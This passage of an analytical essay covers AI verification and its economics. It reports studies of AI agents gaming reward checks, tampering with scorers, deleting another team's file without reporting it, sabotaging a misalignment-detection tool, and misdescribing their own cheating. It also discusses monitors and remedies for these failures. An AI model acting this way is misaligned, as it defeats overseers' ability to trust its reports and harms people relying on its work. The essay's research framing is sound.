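It is hard to tell which way the reliance on Qwen biases the results. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the team expected. The team suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize cheating from one problem to another, since OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized it much more easily after direct training on examples. But in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen models learned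 to cheat, while a Llama model of similar size resisted it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models consistently learned to exploit the flaws in all four of its training scenarios.

### Cheating by current models

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designer intended. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents do this on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report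 it.

The rates below come from Gray Swan's page and from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026):

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
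| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each scenario can add at most 4 percentage points to a model's average, so a single scenario could explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the one between 4.1% and 50.9%. The low rates show that strong models don't have to cheat often on tasks like these. The verifiers used in training may still have been inaccurate, because a developer can also discourage cheating in other ways.

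Cheating rates can be much higher on harder or more adversarial tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. Asking the models about it afterwards was not a reliable test, because AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often called it allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

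*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a security benchmark. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved 26.1% without cheating. A developer who rewarded every pass would have reinforced cheating in more than a third of the passing runs.

In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways and that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

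### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to fool one check may also behave worse elsewhere. In a 2025 Anthropic study, a model that had learned reward hacking later produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misaligned behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Further training on human feedback fixed its behaviour in conversation but not in programming.

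Telling the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the checks worked better. It still learned to exploit them, but it didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. So how a model interprets the cheating seems to matter, as well as the cheating itself. This may be one reason to worry less about Zhang's leaky tests, which rewarded honest mistakes.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* found that models trained on examples of cheating with minor consequences also cheated much more on tasks where the consequences were serious. The researchers trained the models directly on cheating, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary reinforcement learning would lead to the same behaviour.

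Models can also learn to cheat from one another. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models were first trained on another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the cheating solutions from the training data prevented this.

Cheating can spread between agents even when no model's weights change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents could see their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that the checker had accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When they moved to a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen a cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated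 after seeing it. A verifier that correctly rejects a bad answer may therefore still need to hide it from other agents.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Replacing a flawed verifier with one that is more accurate on a fixed test often brings little benefit in training. Gupta and Joshi report that one trained answer checker was far more accurate than a rule-based one, yet using it as the reward raised the final score by only 0.8 points. Another system used a small model to recheck every answer the rules rejected. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer, but the study did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

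Training the judge on known triggers works better against cheating. In one study in the survey, this cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But when the researchers searched for new triggers, they found some that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Developers can also repair the tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and used them to predict fairly well which tests would reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the false positives. In a separate study, an automated system repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another, stronger protections around the scoring of AI agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success,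 but this was during evaluation, not training.

A third option is to use a trusted verifier some of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed verifier and an exact one. Where the flawed verifier alone made performance plateau, an exact check every tenth step was enough to reduce the harm to a delay. Preventing a collapse took an exact check every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger anyway. Once every response contained it, the flawed verifier accepted them all, so the model learned only from the exact checks. If those checks require an expert, using them on half of all steps would lose much of the time that the flawed verifier was meant to save.

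Some methods change the training or the instructions instead of the verifier. Developers who know the verifier's error rates can correct for them mathematically. In one experiment, where the verifier wrongly rejected correct answers depending on their format, this raised the score from 20.4% to 31.2%, but a similar correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. Another team detected a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied cheating and reduced the reward when it appeared. Cheating fell from 99.9% of responses to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Kouremetis told models not to cheat, with increasingly strict warnings. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

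Monitoring can catch some of the cheating that remains. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a model checked about 1,600 records of AI agents doing research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic thinks the model caught most of the attempts because the agents' written reasoning tended to reveal them, but cautions that future models' reasoning might not.

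No remedy in Gupta and Joshi's survey has been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. Nobody has shown that such a defence keeps working as the generator becomes more capable.

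## When people have to do the checking

According to premise 4, generators produce more work than people can check wherever checking stays slow. Suppose a report takes ten hours, seven to write and three to check. If AI writes it instantly, the job still takes three hours, so it gets at most 10/3, or about 3.3, times faster. Cutting the writing to 42 minutes already makes the job 2.7 times faster, so speeding up the writing further adds little.

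The gain is smaller if many reports fail the check. If rejected reports take as long to check as accepted ones, the checking time per accepted report is three hours divided by the share that pass. That is six hours if half pass and ten if 30% pass. At ten hours, using AI to write the reports saves no time compared with a person whose report would have passed the first time.

People can get past this limit by checking less or by giving part of the check to software. Programmers have done both.

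### Twice as many code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another developer normally reviews before it is merged into the main version.

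The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, about 90% of the pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and active developers opened an average of 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same month, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. They add that the company was unusually favourable to AI tools, with no limit on spending.

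The company's total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one other person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes before, there were 310 after. The number that drew a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

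Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, stayed flat as a share of all changes. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

The revert rate is weak evidence about damage that takes longer to appear. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. An undiscovered security hole causes no revert, and neither does code that works but will be hard to modify next year. With less human review, fewer people are also in a position to notice faults.

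AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. If checking takes 20% longer in the ten-hour report example, the limit falls from 3.3 to 2.8.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among developers who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

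### Why releases grew less than code

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what happens further along. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Combining the effects of three generations of AI tools, they estimated these increases:

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
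|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Their explanation is a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Where AI does the work, a person still has to review it:

usable output = the smaller of (AI output) and (φ × hours of review)

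Here φ is the amount of AI output a person can review in an hour. A developer who can review five changes an hour and has two hours can review only ten, so an eleventh adds nothing.

How much of a gain reaches the next stage depends on θ, which measures how strongly a stage responds to the one before, and σ, which measures how easily extra input from that stage can replace human effort. When σ is below 1, even unlimited input raises the next stage's output by a limited factor:

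largest possible gain = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Demirer and colleagues estimate θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25, which gives 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Unlimited code would raise the number of files by at most 59%. If people put in the same effort as before, applying the model's formula at each later stage leaves a gain of about 9% in releases. These estimates come from autocomplete tools alone, and Demirer and colleagues call them suggestive. Newer agents also help with the later stages, so their gains shrink less.

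Review can explain only part of the difference between code and releases. Most of the drop, from 17.3 to 2.5, comes before anyone reviews a pull request, and some of it may be only because AI writes longer code. A release also needs testing, design and a decision that the product is ready. And a project that releases a new version every month may put more into each one.

The company that He and colleagues studied still merged 85% of its pull requests, compared with 91% before, and much of that code went through with less human attention. This supports premise 4, but it also suggests that review need not hold code back, since the extra code didn't pile up waiting for reviewers.

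More checking might not have made the extra software useful, either. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were poor or users never found them.

### Refereeing proofs written by AI

Mathematicians can't rely on a proof until someone or something has checked it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians had not published. The systems produced 39 proofs of up to 12 pages each. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days in June to grade them, with two or three referees for each proof.

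At least one system produced a passing proof, meaning one that needed at most minor revisions, for seven of the ten problems. If all 30 referees worked for both days, grading took about a day and a half of expert time per proof, including the proofs that failed. Some wrong answers also cost almost $1,000 in model charges, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

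The proofs were also awkward to check. Referees repeatedly found that they explained routine steps in meticulous detail but the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Human authors who are careful with small steps are usually careful with large ones too, but referees couldn't assume that here.

AI can screen proofs before an expert sees them. In *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, an AI verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. The experts had to read less than a tenth of the candidates. With only 17 cases, the result is compatible with a long-run error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs. The experts' review of accepted proofs also can't show how many good ones the verifier rejected.

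Other results are less perfect. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts rechecked 29 errors reported by an AI judge and confirmed 26 of them. The judge had marked the other three proofs down for leaving out a case that the human proof covered but the problem didn't require. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the severity of faults in proofs from withdrawn conference papers. In a test of only 30 proofs, the model rated a flawed proof as worse than a sound one with probability 0.81.

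### What is left after Lean

Lean checks proofs automatically, so experts don't have to read them, whether they succeed or fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a search for formal proofs of 353 statements based on problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The search resolved nine of them. A failed attempt in Lean wastes computing time, but no referee has to find the mistake in it.

People still have to check the formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems written in Lean, makes this easier by including simple special cases of open problems. If a system disproves a case known to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. The amount of checking needed depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that conjectures about sequences of whole numbers carry relatively little risk of such errors, because they use elementary operations instead of long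 chains of definitions.

Lean can't establish that a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that one AI proof of an Erdős problem turned out to answer a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a larger effort in which AI screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open and experts evaluated the results. The effort settled 13 of them, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. Finding those solutions was useful, but someone had to search old papers to learn which results were new.

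### Choosing between research ideas

Nobody can check a research proposal step by step, because its value depends on work that hasn't happened yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models and people judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote several proposals for each research question. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

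Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answer for 77% of these pairs. A stricter measure, using only the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

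The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues report that the lowest scored about 41%. Each score is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so the test can hardly rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so that strength doesn't seem to carry over to this kind of judgement. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it.

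The comparison somewhat favors the people, because the researchers could talk to a colleague before answering and the test keeps only the cases where they felt sure. One commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also treats the researchers' preference as the correct answer, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

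Stricter instructions help models catch unsound work, but also make them reject more sound work. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 70B recognised only 5.4% of the research proposals that experts had judged unsound, while approving all the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones.

### The verification burden in office work

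Most office work has no proof checker or panel of referees, so people have to check AI outputs themselves. In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes the resulting "verification burden" as the effort of regaining control over work that a person has partly handed to a machine but is still responsible for.

Checking has no clear stopping point. Someone writing a briefing usually knows when it is good enough, but someone checking one doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Suppose 2% of briefings contain a serious error and a 20-minute check catches 80% of them. If the check finds nothing, the chance of a serious error falls to about 0.4%. A second check would lower it further, but never to zero.

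Rare errors also make checking tedious. At those rates, a worker spends almost 21 hours on checks for each error found. Feigh compares this with airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. When a worker does find an error, it has to be corrected and the result checked again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when the fix took more work.

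AI systems also present good and bad work in the same confident voice, so the style gives few clues about where the errors are. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham gives a simple model of this, in which a reader sees only the sum of a document's quality and its polish. As long as good authors also polish their work more, a polished document is probably a good one. Once AI makes polishing easy for everyone, the reader learns much less from polish and has to rely on something else, such as the author's reputation.

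The third source of the burden is responsibility without control. In 1985, the cognitive engineer David Woods described this as a double bind in which the machine makes the practical decisions but the person remains responsible for the result. A manager who signs an AI-written budget may not be able to explain a certain figure in it, and may lack the time or authority to find out where it came from.

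Feigh's sources show why the speed of a first draft is a poor measure of productivity, but, as Feigh acknowledges, they don't give a general figure for how much work checking takes. Many of them also predate current models. Better models make fewer errors, so workers have less to correct but find it harder to stay alert for the errors that remain. Workers can't yet skip the check. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

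### Letting AI do the checking

Cunningham expects much of this burden to pass to AI. He predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which models have confirmed that the facts are accurate, the argument is consistent and the central idea is new. Users would ask for an answer and a way to verify it, as programmers already ask for a program and its tests. For instance, another model can look up each citation in a legal memo. Cunningham thinks language models may be better at reviewing work than at writing it.

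He also shows why cheap checking and cheap ideas are worth more together. Suppose one idea in ten is worth $100, the rest are worth nothing, and one good idea is enough. If a check costs $20, no idea is worth checking, even if there are a thousand of them. If a check costs $5, checking a single idea gains $5 on average. With an endless supply of ideas, someone can keep checking until they find a good one, which takes ten checks and gains $50 on average.

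Developers' experience so far is more mixed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, and up to 46% used it to draft comments that they then edited or discarded. The results don't show that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review. However, they are correlational, and the interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they are already overloaded. AI review also creates work, since 89% of developers said they check whether its comments on a change are valid.

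Having a different model do the checking helps only partly, because models from different companies share many errors. It helps more if the verdict depends on something other than a model's judgement. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a model turns each numerical error a reviewer reports into a small calculation, a second call to the model checks that the numbers appear in the paper, and a computer runs the calculation. This prevents arithmetic mistakes, though the model can still choose the wrong calculation.

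Quotations can serve the same purpose. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) uses a model to judge reviewers' complaints that a paper leaves something out. The model may reject a complaint only if it quotes at least eight consecutive words from the reviewed paper as evidence, and a program confirms that the words are there. This prevents the model from relying on an invented passage, but it can still misread a real one.

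Planted errors show how much a checker misses. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* inserts known errors into copies of real papers and counts how many the AI reviewers find. A company could do the same with its own documents, using only errors its generator tends to make, since a similar checker is most likely to miss those. It would also need people to examine a random sample of approved work, because planted errors can't represent mistakes nobody has thought of.

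How much time this saves depends on how far people trust the result. In the ten-hour report example, an AI that reliably did four-fifths of the checking would leave a person 36 minutes of work and raise the limit from 3.3 times to almost 17. If the person rechecks everything the AI has checked, the limit stays at 3.3.

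## The argument that value moves from producing to checking

According to premise 5, checking earns more than producing when checks are scarce and answers are abundant. This is because producing and checking are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. Suppose a drug company has $10,000 to look for a useful compound. Software proposes candidates for $1 each and a laboratory test costs $99, so the company can propose and test 100 candidates. If proposals become free, it can test 101. If the price of a test halves instead, it can propose and test 198. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, concludes more generally that when checking costs much more than generating, the capacity to check is the main limit on the rate of discovery.

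People who do the remaining human work don't automatically earn more. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a lawyer when AI does 90% of the job. The lawyer can give the other 10% more attention, and a better, cheaper service may attract new clients. But if each case takes a tenth of the time and clients bring no more cases, the firm needs far fewer lawyers.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that automation can raise workers' income when the tasks left to them are bottlenecks. For example, suppose a job's value is $100 multiplied by the quality of each of two tasks, rated from 0 to 1. Improving the second task from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $5 if the first is rated 0.5, but $9 if AI has raised the first to 0.9. Premise 5 assumes that checking is one of these bottlenecks.

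### Two costs and four zones of work

The most developed version of the argument is the February 2026 model by Catalini and colleagues, which weighs each task's falling cost to automate against its cost to verify:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether an output was right, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay toward the cost of checking because the checker remains responsible until the result is known. This probably overstates the cost in slow cases, since one investor can be responsible for dozens of investments at once.

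More experienced checkers work faster because they can often foresee the result. But they also charge more, which can make each check more expensive. If doubling a checker's experience halves the time a check takes but raises the wage 2.8 times, each check costs 1.4 times as much.

Firms use agents for a task when automation costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to check the work when verification costs less than the budget they have for it. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The numbers below describe an invented economy with 100 tasks:

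| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cost less than people | Safe industrial zone: 35 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 25 tasks |
| People cost less than agents | Human artisan zone: 15 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 25 tasks |

The verifiable share is the safe industrial zone, or 35% of tasks. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably (60%) minus the share that people can afford to check (50%), which is 10 points. This understates the problem, because agents do 25% of all tasks without anyone being able to afford to check them. The gap is smaller than 25 points because it also subtracts the artisan tasks, the 15% that people can afford to check but agents can't do affordably. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that artisan tasks can even make the gap negative.

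If computing becomes so cheap that agents take over all 100 tasks, the 15 artisan tasks move into the safe zone and the 25 tacit tasks move into the risk zone. Half of all work is then unchecked, a gap of 50 points. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate the risky tasks anyway, because firms keep the savings while others bear part of the harm.

### Where the next generation of checkers comes from

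The model also explains why checkers might become scarcer over time. People gain experience by working or practising, and they gradually lose it:

long-run experience = (time working + time practising) / yearly rate of loss

Suppose people spend 60% of their time on routine work that teaches them something, and experience fades by 10% a year. Their experience eventually settles at 0.6/0.1 = 6. If AI reduces the routine work to 20% of their time, that level falls to 2, and each check costs three times as much at the same wage. Simulated practice for the other 40% of their time would restore the old level, but somebody would have to pay for it. The decline is slow, taking about seven years to get halfway.

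Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite a study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaced work instead of assisting with it. This fits the mechanism, but the effect on expertise won't be visible for years.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models which novices train with which experts, which the simpler formula leaves out. Novices learn by working beside experts. They have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't have yet, so they work in exchange for training. When AI takes over some of that work, output rises at once, but the best experts need fewer novices, so some novices learn from weaker experts instead. This can slow growth even if the number of entry-level jobs stays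 the same.

The effect can also go the other way. Suppose a leading expert runs one project with four novices, and AI reduces the number needed per project to two, so two novices must leave. But if AI also saves the expert enough supervision time to run three projects, six novices can learn from the expert. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like the first case.

Experienced checkers face a different threat, because records of their corrections help train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". An expert who refuses to take part achieves little, because a rival with similar knowledge can sell the same corrections. The curse makes experts less necessary, but the loss of junior training makes them scarcer, and the model doesn't determine which has the stronger effect on their pay.

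### What the model derives and what it assumes

| Claim | Basis in the model |
|---|---|
| Agents' abilities outgrow people's capacity to check | Derived, but from cost formulas in which computing power lowers only the cost to automate |
| Less routine work makes checking more expensive | Derived, given that automation reduces routine work and wages stay fixed |
| Agents drift from what people want unless people keep correcting them | Derived from an assumed rule for how fast they drift |
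| Using AI to check AI makes the drift much worse | Assumed, through a penalty that nobody has estimated |
| Experts train their replacements | An extension outside the core model |
| Pay and profits move to those who check | Sketched, not derived |

The last row matters most for premise 5, because the core model takes wages and checking budgets as given and so can't show that either will rise. Catalini and colleagues discuss pay, liability and market structure later in the paper, and leave the full mathematics for an updated version.

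They also assume that checking and producing are complements, by choosing this formula:

effective labour = (steering and checking)^(1 − α) × (measurable work)^α

If α is one half, four times as much measurable work doubles total output and doubles the value of an extra hour of checking, as premise 5 requires. But if each input earns what it adds, checking gets half of the income both before and after the change. Checkers earn more per hour because the total has grown, and no share of the income has moved from producing to checking.

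A different formula would give a different answer. If usable output is the smaller of what AI produces and what people can review, surplus AI output is worth nothing, and reviewers could claim almost all the income. If AI production and human review can easily replace each other, the reviewers' share shrinks as AI output grows. Catalini and colleagues chose their formula because it is simple to work with, and they did not estimate which case is closest to reality.

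### What one check is worth

Suppose a right output earns a firm $100 and a wrong one costs it $200. A perfect check lets the firm discard every wrong output and avoid that loss. If 20% of outputs are wrong, the average output earns $40 without checking (0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $200) and $80 with it, so the firm should pay up to $40 for a check. If only 2% are wrong, a check is worth at most $4.

| Outputs that are wrong | Average profit without a check | Average profit with a perfect check | Most a check is worth |
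|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0 (the firm uses none) | $20 | $20 |
| 50% | $0 (the firm uses none) | $50 | $50 |
| One in three | $0 | $67 | $67 |
| 20% | $40 | $80 | $40 |
| 2% | $94 | $98 | $4 |

When more than a third of outputs are wrong, using them unchecked loses money. A better generator then makes each check more valuable, because more of the checked outputs are usable. The drug company is in this position, since it would never sell an untested compound. Once the generator is good enough to use without checking, further improvement makes each check less valuable, because checking now only removes errors and there are fewer to remove. For routine work, producing and checking are therefore partly substitutes, contrary to premise 5.

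Total spending on checks can still grow. When the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the total value of checking stays the same if the firm produces ten times as many outputs, if each wrong output costs $2,000 instead of $200, or if volume rises fivefold and the loss per error doubles. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, the best checking budget likewise rises with liability and the amount of work agents do, and falls as agents become better aligned with what people want.

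As error rates fall, an imperfect check loses its value sooner than a perfect one. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong outputs but also rejects 5% of right ones. At a 20% error rate, it saves $32 per output by catching wrong ones and loses $4 by rejecting right ones, so it is worth $28. At a 2% error rate, it saves $3.20 and loses $4.90, so the firm would be better off without it even if it were free.

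Better AI can also reduce the number of checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who lets AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then checks only the report. Adding another step to this chain makes a mistake more likely but requires no extra check. As AI becomes more reliable, firms can use longer chains, so each check covers more work.

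*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, as in the example above. With the payoffs from the paper's main illustration, a worker of moderate ability (α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the paper's notation) would catch about 58% of errors when the AI is right 65% of the time, and would stop checking when its accuracy is above about 94%. The employer has more at stake, and at 95% accuracy would still want the worker to catch about 60% of errors.

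The same model offers some support for premise 5. Before AI, its workers differ only in how efficiently they do the task. With AI, a worker's value to the employer depends mainly on skill at checking, and small differences in that skill can lead to very different choices about when to rely on AI.

### Checks that become cheap

Catalini and colleagues, in their model, count a check as verification only while software can't do it, and as execution once it can. The claim that verification stays scarce is therefore partly true by definition.

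The definition doesn't settle how much checking remains or whether anyone will pay for it, so the argument still has some content. A fair test would list specific checks today, such as reviewing a supply contract or reading a medical scan, and track what people earn from them. Pay for all the listed checks could fall even as new kinds of scarce checking appeared. An investor who had bought a company that does the listed checks would then lose money, even though the theory would still be right by its own definition.

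Cunningham expects AI to take over much of today's costly checking, and thinks the effect on the value of an author's reputation depends on what makes a statement true. Reputation matters less when the standard is human judgement, as with whether a joke is funny, because a model can learn to apply that standard. It matters more when the truth depends on the outside world, as with whether a medicine works. For a medicine, the scarce input may be the clinical trial, and an expert's opinion could lose value too.

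Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker shares the generator's blind spots. The experiments on correlated errors support this, but they don't show that the harm from shared blind spots outweighs the benefit of the extra check.

A developer can also train the generator to check its own work, as DeepSeek did for mathematical proofs. If this lowers the error rate from 20% to 2%, the value of a separate check falls from $40 to $4. Good checking has created a lot of value, but the company that makes the generator can charge for it. Independent checkers would keep the buyers who need to find errors that the generator's own checks miss, or who want someone else to take responsibility for the result.

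Where checking stays expensive, large suppliers may benefit. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) considers firms that could assemble a service from AI components made by different companies. Agents make the assembly easier, but the firm still has to defend the result. If it can't afford to check the output, it has more reason to buy the whole service from one integrated provider. The paper predicts that integrated providers will lose some of this advantage if better evaluation tools make checking easier. Like the other economic arguments here, this one is theoretical.

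### Why a scarce check may earn little

A checker's income depends on competition and costs as well as on the check's value to the buyer. Suppose a check is worth $40 to the buyer and costs $10 to carry out. If many people can do it, competition pushes the price towards $10 and the buyer keeps most of the benefit. A sole supplier could charge almost $40. If the check costs $50 to carry out, nobody buys it, however scarce the skill is.

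Lasting profits therefore require something that keeps competitors out. Catalini and colleagues suggest two barriers: private records of how systems fail, and enough capital to pay when they do. In Murray's article, Catalini predicts that the companies that can underwrite these risks "will be the ones that profit", and calls the business "liability as a service", in which the customer would buy a result with a guarantee.

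A guarantee doesn't always require much checking, though. At a 2% error rate, errors cost an average of $4 per output. An insurer could charge slightly more than that and check only a sample, to confirm that the error rate hasn't changed. This works when errors are independent and money can repair the damage, but not when one flaw affects thousands of customers at once or an error kills someone. So underwriting profits may go more to owners of capital than to expert checkers.

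Some buyers may not want to pay for checking. If a firm bears only a tenth of the $200 loss and its customers bear the rest, a check at a 20% error rate is worth $4 to the firm instead of $40. Checking also produces tools and knowledge that competitors can use, which gives each firm a reason to let others do it. And if customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they have no reason to pay more for checked work.

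Catalini and colleagues accept all of this, but expect too little checking unless governments intervene. They propose strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit records, which would make firms bear more of the losses they cause. They say such rules create the demand for verification. Premise 5 is therefore partly a prediction about law, because even if technology makes checking scarce, someone must have a reason to buy it.

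### Human judgement as the scarce complement

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, suggest a different scarce input, human judgement. Their 2018 book *Prediction Machines* treats AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as filling in missing information. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*, Agrawal explains that cheaper prediction raises the value of the human judgement used with it and lowers the value of whatever competes with it.

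Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's formal results are more qualified. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) found that better prediction makes some types of judgement more valuable and others less. In another paper, they found that prediction and judgement are complements only if judgement is not too difficult.

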